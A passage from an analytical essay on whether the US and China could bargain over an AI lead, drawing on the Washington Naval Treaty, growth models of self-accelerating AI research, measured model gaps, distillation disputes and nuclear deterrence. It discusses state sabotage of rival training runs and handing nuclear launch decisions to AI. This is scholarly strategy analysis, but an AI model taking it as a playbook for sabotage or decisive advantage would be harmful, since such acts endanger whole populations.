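If the rival expects to catch up undisturbed, the leader in this example gains nothing by fully compensating it for accepting the limit, because the compensation equals what the leader would have lost anyway. The deal makes sense only if the limit also prevents something that would hurt both sides, such as an expensive race or a dangerous accident. Proponents of a lead-based regime believe the limit would do this, so there may be a gain to share.

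The larger difficulty is that the limit leaves the rival unable to enforce the compensation it receives for accepting it. Once its chance of winning is fixed at 0.3, it can secure only 24 per cent by fighting. The leader could withhold the other 15 points, and the rival could not stop it. Those transfers have a present value of 3.04, more than three full rounds of benefits. A rival that understood this would want a good part of them before the limit took effect.

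The rival loses much less from a temporary limit than from a permanent one. If it receives 24 per cent during the limit and reaches parity afterwards, it loses 0.69 from a five-round delay and 1.22 from a ten-round delay, compared with 3.04 from a permanent limit. A right to review the limit or withdraw also gives the leader a reason to continue its transfers, because the rival can leave if they stop. But the threat of leaving works only if the rival keeps the people, factories and knowledge it would need to catch up, which means the leader faces the same shift in power when the agreement ends.

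A rival that expects to fall further behind, however, may accept an inferior share without extra concessions, because the limit preserves its present relative strength. Japan was in roughly this position when it agreed to a smaller navy in 1922.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had a stronger economy and wanted a fleet "second to none". Japan was also building warships quickly. Relations between Britain and the United States were tense enough that in 1919 Edward House, an adviser to President Wilson, compared them to relations between Britain and Germany before the war.

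The United States invited the other naval powers to a conference in Washington. At the first session, on 12 November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates by listing the ships he wanted each of the three largest navies to destroy. The United States would scrap all 15 capital ships (battleships and battle-cruisers, the largest warships of the time) that it was building, after spending about $330 million on them. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* gives their combined size as 618,000 tons and lists another 15 older American ships, of 227,740 tons, to be scrapped. With the British and Japanese ships, the total came to 66, according to Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020).

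Japan wanted a fleet 70 per cent as large as the American or British one. Its navy minister and chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, presented this as necessary for the country's safety, with the full support of the cabinet, according to a contemporary report summarised in Warshipsresearch's *The Japanese proposal for limiting* (2016). The treaty gave Japan 60 per cent. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these limits on total tonnage:

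| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Share of the American limit on capital ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

In return, Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, while the United States could finish two ships and Britain could build two. More importantly, the three countries agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong, Formosa and several Japanese island groups, but not Hawaii or Japan's main islands. State Department records from 1936 trace the clause to a private conversation between Kato and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, on 1 December 1921. Without well-equipped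 bases nearby, a larger American fleet would have found it hard to fight in Japanese waters, so Japan could be reasonably safe at home with 60 per cent.

Japan also had good reason to fear a naval race. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japanese moderates thought a race would heavily burden the economy, and that Kato recognised the treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as his own. If the United States had finished its 15 new ships and kept them alongside the 18 the treaty allowed, it would have had about 1.12 million tons. Japan would have needed some 670,000 tons to stay at 60 per cent of the American total, more than twice what it kept under the treaty.

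Chadefaux treats the treaty as a successful negotiation over power, and it does support his argument that states can agree to build less. But he thinks it mainly restrained the fast-growing American navy. The country with the best prospects in an arms race made the largest visible sacrifice, and the smaller power accepted a ratio it might not have been able to maintain by competing. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence that a rival confident of catching up would accept permanent inferiority.

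Japan also did not accept its inferiority permanently. Any party could request a conference if a change in circumstances affected its security, and the United States had to arrange one after eight years to consider technical developments. A country at war could suspend most of its obligations. Any member could end the treaty for everyone with two years' notice, but no earlier than the end of 1936.

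Japanese opposition grew in the meantime. Prime Minister Hamaguchi agreed to further limits in London in 1930, which right-wing politicians and much of the military saw as a betrayal. A gunman shot him later that year. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. In 1936 American officials were still discussing whether Japan had made new inquiries about renewing the ban on fortifications, the part of the treaty that had done most to protect Japan.

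The treaty was in force for a little over 13 years. Similar limits on AI would be harder to maintain, partly because warships were easy to count and slow to build. Governments had six months to remove a ship's guns and other fighting equipment, and eighteen months to finish scrapping it. They could destroy chips similarly, but they could not be sure of destroying every copy of a model. A review after eight years would also come far too late for AI.

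Competition can move to whatever an agreement leaves out. The Washington treaty limited the size and guns of individual cruisers but not their total number, and the navies soon began competing in cruisers instead. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's warning about naval limits in a time of rapid technical change. A cap on chips could similarly push states to compete more intensely on algorithms, which are harder to observe.

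The naval limits also saved money for every country that signed, whereas limits on AI could slow their signatories' economic growth. Distance protected Japan because a fleet becomes less effective as it moves away from its bases. That protection is hard to reproduce with AI, since cyberattacks do not weaken with distance. A state with 60 per cent of the leader's computing power would need some other reason to feel safe.

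## Whether an AI lead shrinks or grows, and which side then cannot be trusted

Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922 partly because it expected to fall further behind in an open race. China's attitude to limits on AI would also depend on whether it expected to gain or lose ground on the United States, and opinion about that has changed quickly. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months. The side gaining power has to make the promises that are hardest to believe, so an agreement designed for a shrinking lead may not suit a growing one.

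### What makes a lead shrink

Following another AI developer usually takes less work than leading. The first developer of a new kind of model has to try many ideas that fail. Once it releases the model, others know the result is possible and roughly where to look. Researchers publish some of their methods, and staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including what did not work.

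Estimates by the research group Epoch AI show that a follower can nearly match a leader's model with far less computation. The American company xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. Six months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.1, which got almost the same score on Epoch's general measure of capability after about a hundredth as much computation. Grok 3 may have been unusually inefficient, and these figures exclude the experiments that came before the final training run. Even so, a state could spend a great deal on a lead that others can close for much less money.

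*Distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a more direct way to follow. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade the work of the model it is training. Both methods require only ordinary customer access, not the other company's code or *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. But a developer that relied on distillation alone would probably stay somewhat behind the model it was copying, so the method is better suited to closing most of a gap than to overtaking the leader. The developer also could not copy a model that nobody outside the other company could use.

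Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, help all followers at once. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so both its Chinese competitors and American companies could build on the model. A country that publishes its best models can catch up this way, but it would find it hard to keep a lead.

Espionage could close a gap in AI capability very quickly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model at scale. To keep up with the leader's next model, the thief would also have to steal again or learn by then how the first one was made.

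### What makes a lead grow

A country with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments, and run more copies of each model. Epoch AI's figures suggest that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, another leading model of 2025, though Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. National shares of computing power are harder to establish because many data centres are secret. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify in early 2025, and China 15 per cent. Its data covered only a minority of the world's total.

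Money can turn an early lead into a larger one. A company with a better model can charge more or attract more customers, then spend the revenue on chips to train the next model. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar loop in which better AI attracts investment in both AI companies and hardware. But a company can earn this revenue only by letting customers use its model, and some of them may be distilling it.

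A company can avoid that risk by withholding its best model and using it internally. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) dates one recent case in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Anthropic's employees could use a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026. The company launched the model under a special programme on 7 April, and about nine weeks later it publicly released Fable 5, a model of similar ability. Its own researchers therefore had up to 15 weeks with such a model before ordinary customers, or anyone hoping to distil it, could use one.

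Those weeks matter more if the withheld model can do AI research. Rendall and colleagues argue that the early stages of such feedback may already be visible, because AI coding agents are now crucial to building AI systems. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also say a small initial American lead could compound into a much larger one.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Whether this feedback makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Let *A* be the quality of a country's AI software, measured by how much useful work the software gets out of a given stock of chips, and let *E* be the research effort spent on improving it. A simple model is

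growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E* / *A*^(1/*r*),

where *k* is a constant. More effort speeds progress up, while the term under the fraction slows it down as the easier discoveries run out. The parameter *r* is the number of times that software quality doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. A low *r* means that improvements get harder to find quickly.

As long as people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good then does twice as much research on those chips, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

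growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*).

If *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up research by more than the greater difficulty of the next one slows it down, so progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind, and the leader's software takes one year to double in quality for the first time. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the rival's.

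| Value of *r* | Leader's advantage after one year | Leader's advantage after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 4.9 times |

The gap is six months in every case. When progress accelerates, more progress happens in six months, so a rival that stays six months behind can still become much weaker relative to the leader. It could even cut its delay to three months and be further behind in capability than when it started.

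The model leaves out several things that would slow the leader. AIs doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to think, and people may remain responsible for some steps. *r* would also presumably fall as software approached whatever limits there are. With *r* at 2, the equation predicts infinite quality after about three and a half years, so it must stop being accurate before then. No measurement has settled whether *r* is above 1 for research on the most advanced models, so a government can neither rule out a runaway lead nor count on one.

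### How far behind Chinese models are

Most careful measurements in 2026 put the best public Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found a gap of about eight months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains the method, which comes from the design of school examinations. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. It used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

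On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that the Chinese model had an even chance of solving, the American model would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. In one mathematics competition V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, which leaves almost no room for a gap to appear. But on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, and developers cannot easily train for a test they have never seen. CAISI is part of the American government, but British and private evaluators have also found gaps of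 several months.

| Evaluator | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
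| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow cyber tasks and looked for earlier closed models with similar success rates. In 2025 it had found open-weight models 6–10 months behind closed ones on its internal tests, so the results suggest that the gap has narrowed. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap for models in general had fallen from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

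The two estimates for Kimi K3 come from the same analyst. The first is preliminary and uses an index that, like CAISI's, accounts for the difficulty of each test. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, gives more than half the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 considers that index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

The gap looks even smaller in percentages. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed" in the spring, when Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. These figures are hard to interpret because a few points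 near the top of a test may represent months of progress.

Even a gap measured in months can mislead. Epoch AI found that its index of the most capable models had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would have taken almost seven months. The leading closed models therefore seem to have been improving faster, so each month of delay now represents more capability. The growth model predicts this when progress accelerates, although a few large releases could also produce the same pattern for a short time.

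An AI lead is normally measured by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the rival's best one today. A government deciding whether to use its lead needs to know how long the rival will take to match the leader's current best model, which is harder to estimate. In July, scaling01 calculated that the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI would each need nearly nine months from April 2026 to match Mythos Preview, and that the trend for all Chinese models implied 11 months. By the normal measure, the gap for Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months.

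### Why public models may understate the gap

Almost all of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If American companies withhold stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider than measured. Adding the 15 weeks for Mythos Preview to the five-month gap for Kimi K3 would give more than eight months. That is a rough upper estimate, because the February version of Mythos Preview may have been weaker than the one Anthropic launched, and Moonshot presumably also had Kimi K3 for some time before releasing it.

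This difference in release policy may not last. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links to a report on a document attributed to DeepSeek. The document would make a model's release terms depend on how it compares with the strongest systems elsewhere. If Chinese companies also began to withhold their best models, American officials would lose much of their ability to tell how close China was.

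General scores may also hide large gaps in the skills that matter most in a conflict. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the benchmarks, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Chinese models have improved at these tasks since early 2025, but CAISI's results over time, which The Decoder summarises, show them consistently behind.

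Scores for single models also leave out how many copies each country can run and how fast those copies run. Two countries with equally good models would have very different amounts of AI labour if one had ten times as many chips.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as standard practice during talks in July.

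Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), one American official said that Washington considered distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The analyst scaling01 found an indirect sign of distillation: some Chinese companies' test scores had risen faster than American companies' since about the autumn of 2025. But scaling01 does not treat this as proof, because catching up is easier than leading, companies may have trained specifically for popular tests, and the comparison picked out the two Chinese companies that happened to be improving fastest.

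The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a new Commerce Department rule and stronger measures by American companies against distillation, which came at about the same time in November. The rule restricts Chinese developers' access to data centres abroad and, together with the companies' measures, is delaying Z.AI's next flagship model, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

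If the gap now widens, that will not prove that distillation had kept it narrow, because Chinese companies are losing chips as well. But if Chinese models keep up without distillation or those chips, Washington's explanation will look much weaker.

The episode also matters for bargaining, because the United States is deliberately trying to turn a shrinking lead into a growing one, and China can see this. China may therefore reasonably treat an American forecast of the gap as partly a statement of American plans.

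### Who has to promise what

Because the rising side's promises are the doubtful ones, the two governments swap roles when the lead changes direction.

| | Shrinking lead | Growing lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rising side | Rival | Leader |
| Promise that is hard to believe | The rival will keep the rules after catching up | The leader will show restraint after pulling away |
| Side tempted to act early | Leader | Rival |
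| Forms that early action might take | Sabotage, or tighter restrictions on the rival | Sabotage, theft of models, or a crash programme |

Whether the lead is shrinking or growing affects which safeguards an agreement needs. If the lead is shrinking, the leader will want inspections that continue after the rival has caught up, and penalties that the rival cannot escape by becoming stronger. If the lead is growing, the rival needs more protection, and rules that only stop the rival from cheating would not address the danger it fears most.

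Patell and Guest identify two reasons for distrusting a leader whose lead is growing. A penalty that would deter it today might seem trivial once it had far more wealth and power. Its intentions could also change, either because new people take office or because the same people want more once they can get more. However, if the rival expects to catch up eventually, or to gain some other strategic advantage, it needs to believe in the leader's restraint only until then.

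### Why a declining leader may also be disbelieved

A leader whose advantage is shrinking may still be untrustworthy. It will have less power to abuse later, but it has that power now and knows that its best opportunity to use it is passing.

Suppose the leader would win a conflict with probability 0.7 today but only 0.5 from the next round on. As in the earlier examples, the benefits are worth 20 in total and fighting destroys 20 per cent of them. The two governments expect to be equals soon, so they sign a treaty that divides everything equally. The treaty is worth 10 to the leader, but attacking at once is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2. Even if the rival let the leader have all of the first round's benefits before the equal division began, the treaty would be worth only 10.5. The leader therefore has a reason to sign, wait for the rival to relax, and attack before the balance changes.

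After the balance has changed, attacking would be worth only 8 to the leader, so it would keep the equal treaty. Its promise is therefore least believable at the start, when the rival must decide whether to lower its guard. A treaty that permanently gave the leader at least 56 per cent would remove the temptation to attack, and the rival could credibly accept it, because even at parity it could secure only 40 per cent by fighting. But the rival would be accepting permanently unequal terms because of an advantage that the leader was about to lose.

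How long this danger lasts depends on the size of the lead and on how long attacks and defences take to prepare. In a simple model of competing AI agents by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, an attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the defender's delay plus the time the defender needs to prepare a defence. To apply this loosely to states, suppose an attack takes eight months to prepare from the day the leader gets a new AI system, and a defence takes two months once the rival has a similar system. With a seven-month lead, the rival is ready after nine months, which is too late, but with a five-month lead it is ready after seven, which is in time. In this example the leader's promise matters only while its lead is longer than six months, and current estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models include some above six months and some below. The real preparation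 times are unknown, and may be quite different for a cyberattack and for a new weapon.

A declining leader also has trouble showing that it does not intend to attack. It would probably respond to a shrinking lead by improving its cyber capabilities and restricting the rival's access to technology, whether or not it planned to use force. The more urgently its officials talk about running out of time to use the lead, the harder it is for the rival to believe their reassurances.

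### When both sides think they are declining

The United States and China can each believe that they are losing ground to the other, even though relative power cannot decline for both at once. The evidence on AI gives each side grounds for this belief. American officials can see Chinese models approaching American ones on popular tests, while Chinese officials can see the American advantage in chips and new restrictions on Chinese companies. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing assessments are imprecise and often wrong. They expect governments to reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

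Such a disagreement can prevent a deal that would be possible if only one side were afraid. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning today, so that fighting now is worth 8 to each. Each also expects the other's chance to rise to 0.78 next round. Each then thinks its opponent will be able to secure 0.78 × 0.8 × 20 = 12.48, which leaves at most 7.52 for itself, or about 7.14 after discounting. Each therefore needs at least 0.86 of the current round's benefits, which total 1, to prefer waiting to fighting. If only one side had this fear, the other could concede that share, but there isn't enough to give both sides 0.86.

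The two sides could try to insure each other, with whichever side gained power compensating the other. Each would expect to receive the payment, so both should like the idea. But the side that owed the money would have just become stronger, and nobody could make it pay.

A limit on power itself has better prospects. Each side would see a freeze as protection against the other's rise. If the freeze held the balance at today's level and divided the benefits equally, it would be worth 10 to each side, compared with 8 from fighting. Mutual fear of decline therefore makes promises about future behaviour less useful, but it can make both sides want limits on AI development, provided they can verify them. If both governments instead expect to pull ahead, neither needs to attack, but neither has much reason to accept a freeze.

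Sharing information could correct mistaken fears, but a government that wants to look strong now also wants to avoid seeming about to become much stronger. Results that would reassure a rival about next year's models might also reveal weaknesses in today's. Public boasting makes this problem worse. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in arguing that the United States should avoid provoking a race. In their view, China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence.

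### When models converge but computing power diverges

Both governments could also be partly right. Bloomberg Intelligence describes American companies as relying on plentiful chips and Chinese companies on efficiency, and it leaves open which approach will do better. Chinese models could keep getting closer to American ones in quality while the United States extended its advantage in chips.

Which side is rising then depends on how the models are used. A single copy of a good model may be enough to find a serious flaw in a rival's software, so China would gain in that area as its models caught up with America's. Research and economic production benefit from running millions of copies, which favours the United States because it has more chips. China would therefore have to promise not to exploit models nearly as good as America's, the United States would have to promise not to exploit its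 much greater capacity to run them, and each would doubt the other's promise.

In the growth model, an advantage in chips alone can become a large lead in software. Suppose that the two countries begin with equally good software but the rival has half as many chips, AI does all the research, and neither country copies from the other. If the leader's software again doubles in the first year, then after three years it will be 1.6 times as good as the rival's if *r* is 0.5, 2.8 times as good if *r* is 1, and 21 times as good if *r* is 2. Equally good models today may therefore be a poor guide to the balance in three years' time. Copying would narrow these differences, which is why access to the leader's models matters so much to a country with fewer chips.

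If both trends continued, they would partly cancel out. Powell's condition depends on how much each side could secure overall by using its power, so a Chinese gain in model quality and an American gain in computing power might leave a net shift too small to rule out agreement. The United States could also limit its chips in return for limits on, or inspections of, China's best models. The two governments would still have to agree on how much a given number of chips was worth, and each would probably worry most about whichever measure it was losing ground on.

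The trends are less likely to cancel out if one follows the other. Chinese models might keep catching up for another year, then fall rapidly behind once AI was doing most of the research and the pace depended on the number of chips. China's relative power would peak in between. Before the peak, the United States would have the stronger reason to act early, but at the peak China would have the most to fear from waiting, because it would expect its relative power to decline from then on.

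## How large the shift would be between nuclear powers, and whether it would provoke an attack

In every example so far, AI changed a state's chance of winning a war, and the winner took the benefits. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either could lose a conventional war and still destroy the other's cities. If better AI cannot remove that threat, it may shift much less power than in those examples, and a state that is falling behind has less reason to attack. If AI can remove it, the shift could be larger than any on record.

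### The case for a very large shift

The best-known argument that the shift would be large is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They think a state with the only superintelligence could develop weapons that gave it military dominance, and they warn that it might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs" (quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

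Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes how a state could get that far. Once automated AI research has widened a small lead, the leader uses its better systems to interfere with rival programmes, which keeps the gap open while it builds an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. Delaney separates a decisive strategic advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a state impose its will with almost no losses. The earlier example in which the rising side could take everything without any loss described an overwhelming advantage. A state with only a decisive advantage could defeat a nuclear power but might lose several cities, and it might decide that victory was not worth that loss.

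Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will sabotage any rival's bid for unilateral dominance rather than wait to see how it turns out, by means that range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Its proponents believe that the superpowers are already in this position, and they want governments to make it more stable, so that both countries develop AI slowly and neither tries to pull far ahead. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, because a leading state that expects sabotage gains nothing by racing.

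The same reasoning is a problem for any plan to win the race first and negotiate afterwards, because the greater the advantage a lead would bring, the more reason a rival has to stop the leader from securing it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then a rival has good reason to fight before the leader gets it. Rendall and colleagues raise a similar objection to Aschenbrenner, who in their reading assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

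### Fearon's case for a much smaller shift

Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon took the opposite view in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons only if it let a state destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in a single strike or stop every weapon the opponent launched.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could not rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent. AI might improve the simulations, but the attacker would have no data from real strikes to check them against. If the target had 500 usable warheads, even a strike that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave five.

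The defender can make the task harder in many ways, most of which don't require advanced AI. It can build decoys. It can choose among attack plans by tossing a coin in private, so that no attacker, however intelligent, could predict the choice without information it cannot get. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and could even move missile submarines into large lakes, out of reach of enemy navies. A cyberattack on the command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the government.

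Fearon thinks perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course in flight or travel among large numbers of decoys, and their owners can program them before launch so there are no later signals to intercept. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its opponent's territory and hide them there. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

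Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet they have not given it any noticeable ability to make the Kim government stop its weapons programme. Fearon writes that conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side would normally win. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A state with superior AI might therefore gain little leverage over anything its opponent considered vital.

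### What nuclear protection does to the model

Suppose each state's nuclear weapons protect a fixed part of the benefits, such as its own territory and government. The other side can never take this part, and neither side will trade it away. The two sides can still contest the rest, which might include trade terms and influence over third countries. The whole stream of benefits is again worth 20. The declining side would win a fight over the contested part today with probability 0.7, and the fight would destroy 20 per cent of that part. From the next round onwards, the rising side could take the whole contested part without any loss.

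If each side can protect 40 per cent of the total, worth 8, then only 4 is contested. Fighting now is worth 8 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 4 = 10.24 to the declining side. If it waits, it can get at most 0.6 this round and 0.4 in every later round, for a total of 0.6 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.2. The declining side would still rather fight, even though its survival is guaranteed. Nuclear weapons have made the shift in power smaller, but they have also reduced the bargaining surplus, because a war over a smaller stake destroys less.

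The result changes if the fight might escalate to nuclear war, because the declining side would then lose everything, including the part that was previously safe. If that part is 40 per cent of the total, waiting becomes the better choice once the risk of escalation exceeds about 20 per cent.

| Share each side can protect | Value of waiting | Value of fighting if it cannot escalate | Risk of nuclear war above which waiting is better |
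|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 11.2 | 91% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 10.7 | 57% |
| 40% | 8.2 | 10.2 | 20% |
| 50% | 10.0 | 10.0 | Any |

A state that could protect nothing would accept an enormous risk to attack, because it would lose nearly everything by waiting, while a state that could keep what mattered most to it would accept far less. If each side could protect 40 per cent, and the rising side's chance of winning the contested part rose only from 0.3 to 0.6, a risk below 1 per cent would be enough to prevent the attack.

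If Fearon is right, AI makes war between nuclear powers much less attractive, but it can still cause a commitment problem over everything nuclear weapons do not protect. How much they protect depends on what each government considers vital. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AI for targeting could gain an advantage in a fight over Taiwan. Governments that disagreed about whether Taiwan was worth a nuclear risk would also disagree about how much power had shifted.

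### Where Fearon's argument is weakest

Fearon's conclusion applies to states whose nuclear forces are well prepared, but submarines and mobile launchers take years to build, and a lead in AI might grow in months. He acknowledges that AI could improve the odds that a first strike against today's forces would succeed, and that the speed of states' response would depend on politics and organisation. A state could therefore expect to be safe in the long run and still fear the next two years. However, the attacker would also need time to turn new ideas into working weapons, because it would have to build factories, train people and settle internal disputes.

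Some responses that preserve deterrence would also make accidental war more likely. Hidden bombs in foreign cities could go off by mistake or fall into other hands. Missiles that needed no signal after launch could not be recalled. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state losing ground might let AI decide when to launch. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions.

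A deeper disagreement is about how to reason about superintelligence. Fearon points out that if people can imagine a superintelligence with any ability that physics allows, they can invent endless threats, and no policy could protect against them. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. He makes one exception, for an AI that could control the minds of the people who run a nuclear force, and admits he has no answer to that. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think a disarming strike is likely.

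Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how fast the technology is advancing. The model supports this argument. Suppose each side can protect 40 per cent of the benefits, and the declining side thinks the balance will either stay the same or shift so far that the rising side can ignore nuclear retaliation and take everything. If an attack carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, no agreement could satisfy the declining side once it thought the chance of that shift was above about 18 per cent. With a 30 per cent risk, the threshold is about 37 per cent. Both thresholds would be higher if an attack only delayed the rival.

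Even if Fearon is right about the technology, his argument might not reassure leaders who see a one-in-four chance that he is wrong. He does not expect many leaders to plan a nuclear first strike in peacetime, and thinks the greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. False beliefs about AI would make such a crisis worse.

Current beliefs seem less alarming. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese officials suggest that they see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller thinks China might even be content to let the United States be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. China could then steal or copy the results and try to use them better. Attacking American laboratories would undermine that plan. These beliefs could change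 quickly after a dramatic demonstration.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

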